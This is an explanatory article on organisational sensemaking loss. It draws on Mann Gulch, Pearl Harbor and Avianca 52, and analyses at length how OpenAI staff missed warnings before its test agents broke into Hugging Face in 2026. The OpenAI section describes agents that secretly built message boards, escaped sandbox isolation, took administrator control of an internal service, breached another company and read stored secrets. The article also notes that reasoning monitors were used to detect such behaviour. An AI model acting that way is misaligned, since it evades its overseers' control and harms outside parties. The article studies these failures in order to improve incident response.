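# Organisational sensemaking loss: when relevant information is shared but not understood or acted on

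## What is lost between receiving a warning and understanding it

Organisational sensemaking loss occurs when an organisation receives information but the people who must respond do not grasp its meaning or urgency. Sensemaking is the process by which people work out together what an unclear event means and what to do about it. A warning is any message, alert or observation that would call for a response if people understood it correctly, even a radio going quiet. Investigators have found this failure behind accidents in spaceflight, medicine and banking. A more recent case, from an AI laboratory, is OpenAI's handling of early signals before its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Much of the theory grew out of one forest fire in Montana.

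### The Mann Gulch fire

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch, a steep valley that runs down to the Missouri River. James Harrison, a fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone, joined them. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, sent the crew down the gulch toward the river to attack the fire from its safer side. At about 5:45 pm, he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch ahead of them and was coming uphill. He turned the men around and, some minutes later, told them to throw away their heavy tools. He then stopped in open grass and lit a fire of his own.

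This was an escape fire, meant to burn off the grass so the crew could lie down in the burned patch while the main fire went past. Dodge called the men in, but nobody came. He lay down in the ashes alone and lived. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey ran for the ridge and got over it through a cleft in the rock, but the other thirteen men died.

Dodge had almost no time to explain himself. In *Mann Gulch Fire*, Rothermel (1993) reconstructed the last twenty minutes from mathematical models of fire spread and the survivors' accounts. He estimated that the main fire was about 50 yards behind Dodge when Dodge struck his match, and that it could cover that distance in 15 to 30 seconds. Rothermel warned that nobody can verify such estimates, but even a generous one leaves well under a minute to teach a frightened crew a technique that, as far as Dodge knew, nobody had shown them.

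How the men understood Dodge's escape fire is less certain than most retellings suggest. The US Forest Service's *Mann Gulch Board of Review* (1949) asked each survivor about it seven weeks later. Sallee, who had been close to Dodge, thought the foreman wanted them to run up alongside the new fire, which might slow the big one. He understood what Dodge had meant only when he looked back from the top of the ridge. Rumsey heard no order over the roar. He remembered thinking the fire was a good idea but could not say whether he had understood why, and supposed he would have gone right in if he had fully understood. Dodge, who had never lit an escape fire before, believed the men nearest him knew he wanted them inside, but doubted they knew what a burned area would do for them.

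Yet when the chairman asked Sallee about the rest of the crew, Sallee said he believed they had all understood and had chosen the ridge because it looked so close. The board leaned toward the same view, concluding that the men would have lived if they had heeded Dodge, their foreman. Rothermel, however, wrote that the crew did not understand why Dodge was burning the grass. The testimony shows that two survivors did not understand what Dodge meant, that one of them did not catch his words either, and that Dodge thought he had made clear what he wanted but not why. It does not settle what the rest of the crew understood. A man who knew that Dodge wanted him to walk through flames, but did not know why, had good reason to keep running.

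### Weick's reading

The fire became a standard case in the study of organisations through the work of the organisational psychologist Karl Weick. His paper *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) draws on a single source, Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and examines why organisations unravel. In his account, the crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround and isolate by ten the next morning, and interpreted what they saw accordingly. Dodge and Harrison had stopped for a meal, and one of the jumpers, David Navon, was taking photographs, which suggested that the fire was not serious. The foreman's later actions did not fit that expectation. He led the crew away from the safety of the river, told them to drop their tools, and finally lit a fire in the middle of the only escape route they could see.

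Weick argued that the crew's roles broke down at the same time. The second in command, William Hellman, normally walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that the men understood them. When Dodge went off to eat, he put Hellman in front, leaving nobody at the back to do this. According to the transcript, Dodge told Hellman to take the rear when he rejoined the crew, but Dodge also testified that Hellman was at the front with him when he lit the fire. He told the board that he had really known only three of the men. In Weick's view, the loss of structure made events harder to interpret, and the confusion weakened the structure further, until the men no longer recognised an order from the foreman as an order. Weick thought a crew might withstand this if each man kept everyone's role in mind and could use that knowledge to rebuild the group.

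Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, repeats a later definition of sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". The words "plausible" and "retrospective" matter for warnings because people settle for an account good enough to act on, even if it is inaccurate, and often act first and work out the meaning afterwards. Weick also distinguishes sensemaking from decision making, with an example from Scott Snook's study of a 1994 incident over Iraq in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters and killed 26 people. Snook came to think that asking why the pilots decided to fire was the wrong question, because once they had taken the helicopters for hostile ones, there was little left to decide.

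### The stages a warning must pass

Most organisations have hours or months to act on a warning, rather than the seconds a crew has on a burning hillside, but they also have more points at which a warning can be lost. Somebody has to receive it, notice it, understand what it means and judge it urgent. Then a decision holder, the person with authority to stop, change or continue the activity, has to take it up, and action has to follow in time.

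The supervisor of the national forest, Arthur Moir, lost one that same evening. At about seven o'clock he was at a camp near the fire. He knew that the situation had changed greatly for the worse, he was sure that the jumpers were on the fire, and he had heard nothing from them by radio. Asked later by the US Forest Service board why this had not troubled him, he said that radios failed frequently and he supposed that something had gone wrong with this one. He was right: the parachute carrying the crew's radio had not opened, and the set had smashed on landing. Most of the crew had been dead for about an hour. Moir had the silence and had noticed it, and a correct explanation for it was enough to keep him from asking anything further. (It probably cost no lives. The doctor who treated the two badly burned men wrote that reaching hospital earlier would not have saved them.)

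The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how losses build up over the stages. It assumes that 100 warnings have arrived.

| Stage | Chance of passing it, given the stage before | Warnings left |
|---|---|---|
| Received | – | 100 |
| Noticed | 0.95 | 95 |
| Understood | 0.80 | 76 |
| Judged urgent | 0.70 | 53 |
| Taken up by a decision holder | 0.70 | 37 |
| Acted on in time | 0.80 | 30 |

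The product, 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, is about 0.30. No stage loses more than 30% of the warnings that reach it, yet about 70 warnings in 100 lead to no action. If the organisation made sure that somebody noticed every warning, the number acted on would rise from 30 to about 31. Raising the chance that people judge an understood warning urgent from 0.7 to 0.9 would instead increase it to about 38. Delivery and opening are the easiest things to count, but in this example improving them would help least.

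Each figure is conditional on the stage before it. The 0.7 for urgency is a share of the warnings that people understood, so an organisation that measured each rate over all incoming warnings and multiplied the results would get the wrong answer. In practice, the stages also influence one another. Somebody who already suspects trouble reads more carefully. A manager who ignored the last three warnings teaches staff not to bother with the fourth. If people start marking more messages as urgent, the manager may take up a smaller share of them. Improving one stage can therefore raise or lower the rates at the others, and the table can't be used to predict by how much.

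Documented cases fall at different points along this line. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) separates warnings that nobody recognises because they do not fit existing beliefs, warnings that people notice but discount, and warnings that people recognise but that rules and roles keep them from responding to effectively. Choo puts the American intelligence agencies before 11 September 2001 in the first group. That July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues that he believed Bin Laden was coordinating an effort to send students to the United States for flight training, but officials generally expected an attack overseas. Barings Bank belongs in the second group. In 1994 its internal auditors reported that Nick Leeson was running both the trading desk in Singapore and the back office, and recommended separating the two jobs. Several of the most senior executives saw the report, but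 by February 1995 nobody had separated the jobs, and $1 billion in losses from unauthorised trading had ruined the bank.

### Failures that look similar

Plenty of warnings come to nothing for reasons other than misunderstanding, and Mann Gulch has traces of three.

Sometimes nobody has the information. When the crew jumped, the pilot thought the operation was routine and saw no spot fires, the small new fires that wind-blown embers start. The regional forester, Percy Hanson, conceded to the board that the service had not predicted what the fire did next. Better interpretation of warnings would not have helped when the crew jumped, because there were still few warnings to interpret.

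Dodge came close to withholding information when he turned the crew around. He had seen the fire across the gulch but, by his own account, said nothing to anyone about the danger until he told them to drop their tools. Rumsey did not know why they had reversed. Dodge was hurrying and not hiding anything, but for those minutes the crew's problem was that they had not been told.

Sometimes people understand a warning and reject it. Dodge heard someone shout "To hell with this, I am getting out of here!" The man may not have known what Dodge's fire was for, or he may equally have known and thought his chances were better on the ridge. Sallee believed the others had chosen the ridge for that reason.

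The distinction matters in practice because rewording the message does not fix the other failures. Missing information calls for better forecasting or more observers, and withheld information calls for making it safer to speak up. If responders, the people or teams expected to act, understood the warning and refused to act, the disagreement is about the risk itself. Evidence of sensemaking loss would show that the responders had the warning but could not, at the time, have said correctly what it meant or how soon it mattered.

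### Where the idea came from

Before Weick, Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) described how an organisation can hold a warning and miss it. The United States was reading Japan's diplomatic code in December 1941, yet the attack surprised it. Wohlstetter's explanation was that the signals, the clues pointing to the real attack, were mixed with far more noise, meaning clues that pointed to other targets or to nothing. Analysts could easily tell the two apart after the attack, but beforehand somebody had to pick out the few clues that mattered from the many that seemed to matter.

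The British sociologist Barry Turner studied this question in accidents rather than intelligence. In a 1976 article and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an incubation period, the time before a disaster when warning signs build up unnoticed or misread. According to Choo, Turner drew on 84 British government accident reports covering eleven years. He found that people worked from wrong assumptions, struggled to handle information in complicated situations, overlooked breaches of precautions because the rules were ambiguous, and were reluctant to fear the worst. Often somebody had the relevant fact, but it was buried among irrelevant ones, or the recipient could not connect it with anything. Wohlstetter had described mainly a problem of selecting the right information. Turner added that people's shared assumptions determine what they select, and that these assumptions can stay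 wrong for years.

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, studied how organisations treat information and the people who bring it. He later sorted organisations into three types: pathological, where people hoard or suppress information for their own advantage; bureaucratic, where information stays in its channel; and generative, where people look for information and take it to whoever needs it. These types describe an organisation's general climate, and an investigator can't use them to find the stage at which a particular warning was lost. Westrum also named the fallacy of centrality, the assumption that one would have heard if something serious were going on. Moir's evening at the camp is close to an example of this.

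### Whether such accounts can be wrong

All this work starts from a known disaster and reasons back, which exposes it to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was after learning what happened. Before the US Forest Service board heard its first witness, for example, its technical adviser told members that some of the public might take the deaths as proof that everything had been dangerous. Sensemaking accounts run a subtler form of the same risk, because after a disaster any earlier oddity can look like a warning that those who stayed calm failed to understand.

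Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, studied the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. They say they searched for several years, without success, for something the case could add to the theory. They then proposed the idea of "trigger traps", in which the fire and weather changed so fast that the crew kept having to restart their sensemaking. That explanation may well be right, but they compared Yarnell Hill chiefly with Mann Gulch, another fatal fire, and two fatal fires cannot show whether crews who return safely also have to keep restarting.

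Researchers have interpreted the Mann Gulch fire in competing ways. Introna (2018), in *On the Making of Sense in Sensemaking*, lists many published criticisms of Weick's model, including its insistence on retrospect and its focus on breakdowns at the expense of ordinary work. He offers an alternative in which people's surroundings shape the sense they make as much as the people themselves do. *Sensemaking revisited* returns to the same fire with ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger and gives more weight to mood. It is hard to think of a fact about the fire that would rule out any of these interpretations.

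At least one of Weick's particular claims looks wrong. He wrote of the crew's "stubborn belief" that they faced a 10:00 fire. A blog post, *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), checked this against Maclean's book and found that smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire, that this crew had given up hope of finishing by morning after about an hour in the gulch, and that the ground hid the fire from them when it turned deadly. The survivors' testimony fits this criticism better than it fits Weick's claim, though it partly supports him. Rumsey said the crew had watched the fire flare up as "a very interesting spectacle", and Sallee did not begin to worry until Dodge turned them back. The crew were unworried for too long, but neither man described them seeing clues and dismissing them, which stubbornness would require.

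Even the testimony may be unreliable. Weick, citing Maclean, reports that in 1951 a member of the inquiry team persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and the district ranger to change what they had said about the timing of key events. The Spokesman-Review adds that while the father of one victim was suing over Dodge's fire, Sallee signed a statement that helped to clear Dodge. The men gave their 1949 answers before the timings were changed, but they were speaking to their employer.

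A fair test of whether misunderstanding causes inaction would record what people understood before anyone knew the outcome. An organisation could take every warning that reaches a team over some months, including the many that will prove harmless, and ask the responder to write down immediately what it means, how soon it matters and what should happen. Judges who do not know the outcome would then compare those answers with what the sender intended. If sensemaking loss is a cause of inaction, warnings that responders restated correctly should lead to timely action more often than those they got wrong, among cases where the sender wanted action and the decision holder had the same authority and resources. If both groups lead to timely action equally often, misunderstanding was not causing the inaction. Simple warnings are easier both to restate and to act on, so a stronger test would pick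 half the warnings at random, have the sender correct any misreading of those, and check whether responders act on them sooner than on the rest.

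## Tracing where a warning was lost: OpenAI in 2026

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.) OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and the report dates these signs precisely enough for an outsider to partly trace how each one moved through the company.

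### How to reconstruct a lost warning

An investigator starts by listing the signals by date and recording who saw each one, what they took it to mean, what they could have done, whom they told, and what the next person knew as a result. The last two items usually reveal where the warning was lost. Suppose an engineer says she told the shift lead about a fault. If the shift lead's notes for the next morning don't mention it, the message was lost between them. If the notes record it as a routine restart, the shift lead received the message, but its meaning was lost.

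This list should include only signals that somebody saw at the time. Traces that nobody noticed until investigators found them belong on a separate list. OpenAI's chronology begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file where it had no reason to write one, and includes a first message between agents on 12 May. OpenAI names nobody who saw either event as it happened. Both events are evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, but they can't show that anyone misunderstood a warning. Listing them with the signals people did see makes the warning look more obvious than it was.

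Each entry also needs a label showing whether it rests on a record from the time, a later memory, or the investigator's inference. Alert logs, tickets, chat messages and handover notes are the best sources for what people thought. Interviews help too, preferably held before the witness has seen the finished chronology. An entry with no evidence should stay blank. Investigators should be especially careful with names, because a later report may call something a "message board" when the people who found it called it stray files.

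The list should include alerts that came to nothing, at least those the same people handled in the same weeks. Dismissing one alert out of three is a different decision from dismissing the three-hundredth that looked like the rest.

The investigator then marks the first stage between receipt and timely action that the signal failed to pass. The evidence often narrows this only to two or three stages.

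### From the first sighting to the link with Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, many of which allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents. In May, during training, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The notes grew into a message board. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through the same service.

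In late June and July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself, without some of its usual safeguards so that it could measure the models' full ability. After staff wiped the first board, agents in this test built another, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 joined the attack.

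The table below applies the procedure to the technical report and its companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The column on what people could have done and the stages in the last column are inferences.

| Date | Who saw what | What they took it to mean | What they could have done | Whom they told, and what the next person knew | Stage at which the signal failed |
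|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | Not stated | Told security staff, or asked for a pause in training | Not stated; leaders handling the July outage did not know of the board | Unclear: somewhere from "understood" to "taken up" |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert about scanning of the internal network to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Activity that did not require stopping the run | Advised a stop, or told the leaders responsible for incident response | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop; OpenAI does not say whom they advised. Those leaders still did not know of the board on 5 July | Judged urgent |
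| 5–6 July | Responders to an outage found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | A security breach of one service | Kept the tests off until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour | They told the service's developer about the flaw. Leaders knew of the breach, but the board and its significance were "not apparent" to them | The breach passed every stage; news of the board did not reach the leaders, or reached them without its meaning |
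| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests after the repair | Not stated | Asked what else staff had seen the agents do | Not stated | No new signal: the earlier losses took effect here |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI staff learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a breach | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Searched OpenAI's records for its agents' contact with Hugging Face | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Understood |
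| 19 July | Responders received an alert about unusual account activity | A problem with ExploitGym, with no known tie to Hugging Face | Stopped the runs, as they did | They began a wider investigation | None |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's agents might be behind the breach | Called Hugging Face, as they did | Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials in its own investigation | None, though the intrusion had ended a week before |

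OpenAI staff therefore saw the board twice before agents broke into Hugging Face, first about six weeks before and then two weeks before. The leaders in charge of the July repair did not know a fact that responders had established eight days earlier.

It is harder to say whether the leaders lacked the information or did not understand its importance. OpenAI writes that "the existence of the improvised message board and the significance" of the agents' communication were not apparent to them. Somebody needed to tell them about the board if they did not know it existed, but if they had heard of it and thought it trivial, telling them again in the same words would have changed little. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X in August that "we" had not been aware of the agents' covert communication at that point, which suggests that he, at least, had not heard of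 it.

### What people could have inferred at each date

Anyone reading the table already knows the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. He told some people nothing about the result and told others that a particular outcome had occurred. Different groups were given different outcomes, so many people were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought had mattered.

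In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who had read an outcome to answer as if they hadn't, or as people who hadn't read it would. Their answers still leaned towards that outcome. Asking reviewers to ignore how a case ended therefore gives little protection against hindsight bias. A better review would give the file as it stood on 27 June, mixed with other alerts from that month, to people who do not know the case and ask what they would do. Since most people who could review this case now know how it ended, the next best method is to use only the evidence staff had on each date and to look first for an innocent explanation.

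In late May there was a fairly good innocent explanation for the agents' behaviour. Internet rules varied between experiments, and some allowed access by a controlled route, so an agent online could look like the result of a wrongly set permission. Agents also left notes for themselves in shared systems, so another note would not necessarily have suggested a conversation. On the same day that agents first reached the internet through the package service, others were using exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face by another route. Nothing indicates that the team saw this, and OpenAI found no evidence tying it to the July breach, though it looks damning now.

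What OpenAI says the team saw was not enough to forecast an attack on another company. If the team knew the rules for that run, it could have inferred that two restrictions had failed, one on internet access and one on contact between agents. The sensible step would then have been to message whoever maintained the sandbox. OpenAI calls the access "disallowed" but does not make clear whether the team thought of it that way in May or investigators chose the word in August.

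The case against the 27 June decision is stronger, though the network scanning also had an innocent explanation. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, and scanning a network is ordinary in a hacking test. The supervisor at Mann Gulch had a similarly good explanation for his silent radio. There is also no sign that on-call staff knew agents had gained administrator access to the package service the previous evening, since OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July.

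But the responders had looked beyond the alert and found agents using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, so a shared message board meant that the isolation had failed and that their test scores might no longer measure what each could do alone. Nobody needed to know about July to conclude this. Even if letting the run continue for an hour or two was defensible, leaders needed to be told that the sandbox was not separating the agents.

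On 5 July, responders had much more evidence. The package service had gone down late the previous day under heavy agent activity, and they found an unauthorised user and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known route and rebuilt the service. This was a competent response to a break-in, and as a side effect it erased the board. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart, and had a new board that afternoon.

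After an OpenAI conference talk in August, *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argued that the company had discovered the board only because of the outage, and that agents could still write to the service after the rebuild. The second point still holds, but the later technical report corrects the first. People at OpenAI had already found the board twice, which is arguably worse.

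Without knowing about the board, whoever approved the restart was dealing with a flaw in a service that staff had already fixed. The board would have shown them that agents could share what they found, so a flaw discovered by one agent could be used by all the others. Even without the board, the takeover by the models under test was a reason to find out, before running the test again, why they had attempted it.

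OpenAI's call to Hugging Face on 17 July is easier to defend. OpenAI was a customer, and customers who read about a breach naturally ask whether their data is safe. Few would ask whether their own software had caused it. Still, less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had cleaned up after a takeover linked to a hacking test, and searching its own records for contact with Hugging Face would have been an easy precaution.

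The search would have come too late to prevent the breach, but it might have prevented agents from reading 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

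That alert and the one on 27 June both came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool and led responders to ExploitGym, yet staff let the run continue in June and stopped it in July. Perhaps the takeover earlier in July had made them warier, or perhaps the July activity simply looked more serious. The news from Hugging Face is not an obvious explanation, because OpenAI says it had no indication of a connection when the July alert arrived. An account of why staff responded differently would help show how on-call staff judge urgency.

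### "Could" or "should"

OpenAI assessed these signals in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have", and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs had contributed to the incident. Both assessments include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight".

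The difference matters because "could" commits OpenAI to very little, since people could have done something differently before any accident. "Should" implies that a person or procedure fell short of a standard that applied at the time. Adding "with hindsight" makes even that ambiguous, because it may mean only that OpenAI would act differently knowing what it knows now.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted the discrepancy and was dismayed that the full report used the weaker word. The failure to pass on the sightings alarmed him more than anything else in the affair, including the security holes. He thought that seeing agents secretly communicate during training should tell staff that something is fundamentally wrong, even if it has done no damage yet. He suspected that OpenAI's staff had judged the problem by its consequences so far.

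That is a plausible account of 27 June, when responders identified the board and on-call staff advised against a stop. Mowshowitz goes further than the evidence for late May when he describes a team that decided not to interfere and not to tell anyone senior. OpenAI says only that the team saw the activity, and that the leaders responsible in July did not know about the board. The team may have kept quiet or told a manager who did nothing, and these failures would need different remedies.

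Press accounts blurred the wording further. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports OpenAI admitting that it "should have spotted" the problem sooner, but the quotation it provides as support uses "could". The Next Web calls the company's verdict "careful", but its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote of an earlier response, which might not have prevented the breach. Staff did respond on 5 and 6 July, and the agents were back online within days.

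The Next Web also writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. One team had seen disallowed access, but it is unclear whether that team understood how the agents were getting out. The leaders handling the July incident did not even know about the board. Saying that a company "knew" something hides the differences in what people within it knew, which a reconstruction is meant to find.

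Given the facts available at the time, "should" seems right for 27 June, at least about telling the leaders, and for the restart on 7 July. "Could" is fair for the call on 17 July. For late May, the answer depends on what the team understood and whom it told, which OpenAI has not said.

### What OpenAI left out

The technical report covers the agents' actions almost minute by minute, and the companion post quotes their reasoning, including what one agent thought on discovering that it had administrator rights. Neither describes what the on-call staff thought on finding the message board. OpenAI's employees appear only as "an internal team", "responders" and "leaders". OpenAI does not explain why the run could safely continue, whether on-call staff had the power to stop it, how many similar alerts they were handling, or who approved the restart. It also does not explain why responders opened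 a security incident only on the evening of 5 July UTC, although the service had failed late the day before.

Other readers noticed different gaps. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance, and reports that IANS's experts still want to know what standards and controls the industry should adopt. The missing staff reasoning matters more than these gaps for tracing a lost warning, though they matter for preventing another escape.

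The independent investigation does not fill that gap. METR and Redwood examined how the agents behaved. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training, including the first board. OpenAI set the study period to begin on 26 June, a day before the on-call decision, but virtually all the transcripts the researchers reviewed came from 7 July or later. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had unusually good access to what the agents wrote, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. An investigation that covered staff decisions would need the tickets and messages from May to July as well as the agents' transcripts.

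OpenAI offers a partial explanation, saying that agents' behaviour can take forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them may require several specialist teams. This would fit the record. People who study models might have seen a curious habit in May, while security staff saw a break-in in July, and neither group had all the information. But OpenAI does not connect this explanation to any particular decision. Staff may instead have understood well enough but felt pressure to keep testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reprinted from The New York Times, describes emails in which two employees had warned executives about monitoring months earlier.

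OpenAI is more definite about technology. It says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the same incident it used to improve it. An alert had also reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach, so another would have helped only if people had treated it differently. This is presumably why OpenAI has also introduced new rules for escalating concerns and pausing runs.

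In August, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response before the incident. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected model behaviour. In one, agents used the package service as a message board to swap requests and answers during training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that any employee can now flag a suspected incident for review by the safety and alignment teams, and that OpenAI will publish the simpler cases within 6 or 12 business days. A team like the one in May would therefore have a way to report what it sees. OpenAI attributed the six incidents to insufficient security controls and to models improving faster than it had expected. Neither cause explains why on-call staff who had found the message board thought the run could continue.

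Any record the on-call staff made on 27 June would be the most useful document OpenAI could still release. If they wrote that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another, and no leader read it, the warning was lost before it reached leadership. If they described the activity only as test traffic that needed no action, a leader could have read the full record and still restarted the tests.

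## Wording a warning so that its consequence is clear

A leader can read every word of a warning and still miss its point. The writer has trouble noticing that the warning is unclear because they know the background, so the message looks complete to them. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

Elizabeth Newton demonstrated the effect in her doctoral research at Stanford in 1990. She asked one group to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and another to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of them. According to the newsletter Monday Morning Memo, the listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers heard the tune in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocking. Tapping is a very poor way to convey a song, so the gap is likely to be smaller in ordinary messages.

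Justin Kruger and colleagues found a smaller gap in email. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), they had people send each other short statements, some sarcastic and some serious, either by email or by voice. Both groups of senders expected recipients to recognise the tone about 78% of the time. Recipients recognised it 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by email, hardly better than guessing. Senders were less overconfident when the researchers first had them read their statements aloud in the wrong tone.

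Recipients seldom correct the mistake, because they overrate their understanding too. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau, Geipel and colleagues seated 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", to convey one of four meanings, and the other picked the meaning they thought was intended. Listeners were right 44% of the time, but speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time and listeners thought so 85% of the time. When both believed the message had got through, they were wrong about half the time. The experiment allowed no questions or replies, so it resembles a status report more than a conversation.

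The curse of knowledge may not fully explain why speakers overestimate how clear they are. In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people who overheard a speaker and knew the intended meaning did not consistently overrate the speaker's clarity. Being the speaker seems to add to the overestimation. If so, a colleague who did not help write a warning can judge its clarity better than the writer can, even if that colleague knows the case.

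Familiar language can lead people to overrate how well they understand a message. The University of Chicago's *All research* page summarises an experiment in which Italian speakers overrated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a distant Chinese language. People in neighbouring professions may make the same mistake, since they share most of their vocabulary and differ over a few words, though the experiment did not test jargon.

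### Hints, and a plane that ran out of fuel

Senders also soften warnings out of politeness or deference. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asked them to write down what they would say. In one incident, the other pilot was flying towards a storm. Captains mostly used commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly used hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which points out an echo on the weather radar but leaves the captain to work out what to do.

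When the risk was higher, commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. First officers' statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose only from 4% to 16%, and hints remained their most common choice. American women showed the same difference between ranks, and European pilots showed it less sharply, although some European first officers switched to commands when the risk was high.

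The researchers then asked 63 pilots to rate how well each kind of wording would get them to act. Captains and first officers both rated statements of shared obligation above commands, even when the risk was high. They also preferred requests that came with a reason, and did not find them less direct. But captains also rated first officers' hints above first officers' commands, which is a reason not to treat the ratings as proof of what works. The pilots were rating sentences on paper, and the researchers had defined effectiveness partly as keeping a good atmosphere in the crew.

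On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 ran out of fuel near New York after air traffic controllers had made it circle on three occasions, for 1 hour and 17 minutes in total. The crash killed 73 of the 158 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the radio calls, all made by the first officer, in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

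At 8:44 pm he told a controller, "I think we need priority". When the controller asked how long the plane could wait, he said about five minutes. He added that it no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, its alternate airport. A second controller, who was phoning ahead to arrange the approach, missed the part about Boston. He told the next controller only that the plane could circle for five more minutes.

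The crew believed the controllers had understood their situation. At 9:09 the flight engineer said the controllers already knew the flight was in bad condition, and the first officer answered that it was getting priority. Six minutes later the tower told the crew they were third in line.

The first landing attempt failed at 9:23. The captain told the first officer, "Tell them we are in emergency." The first officer acknowledged a new heading and added, "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel". The controller said "Okay". When the captain checked, the first officer assured him that he had already told the controller. Another controller then proposed taking the plane 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked whether it had enough fuel for that. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much". Six minutes later the engines began to fail.

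In Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, "we're running out of fuel" is a hint, but "I think we need priority" has almost exactly the form that their pilots rated most highly. Its weakness was the word "priority", which, unlike "emergency", did not commit the controller to anything definite. The first officer may also not have been softening his message. He was working in a second language after a long flight, and may have thought "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing.

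The NTSB blamed the crew for failing to manage their fuel and to communicate the emergency, and listed a lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing factors. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on the lack of terms, pointing out that pilots already had "Mayday" and "Emergency" (statement reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*). He is surely right about the last ten minutes, when the captain asked for the word "emergency" to be used. A clear term for the stage before an emergency might have helped more at 8:44. In 2012 the International Civil Aviation Organization standardised the calls "minimum fuel", for a plane that can accept no further delay, and "Mayday fuel", for one that expects to land with less than its final reserve.

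### "A serious possibility"

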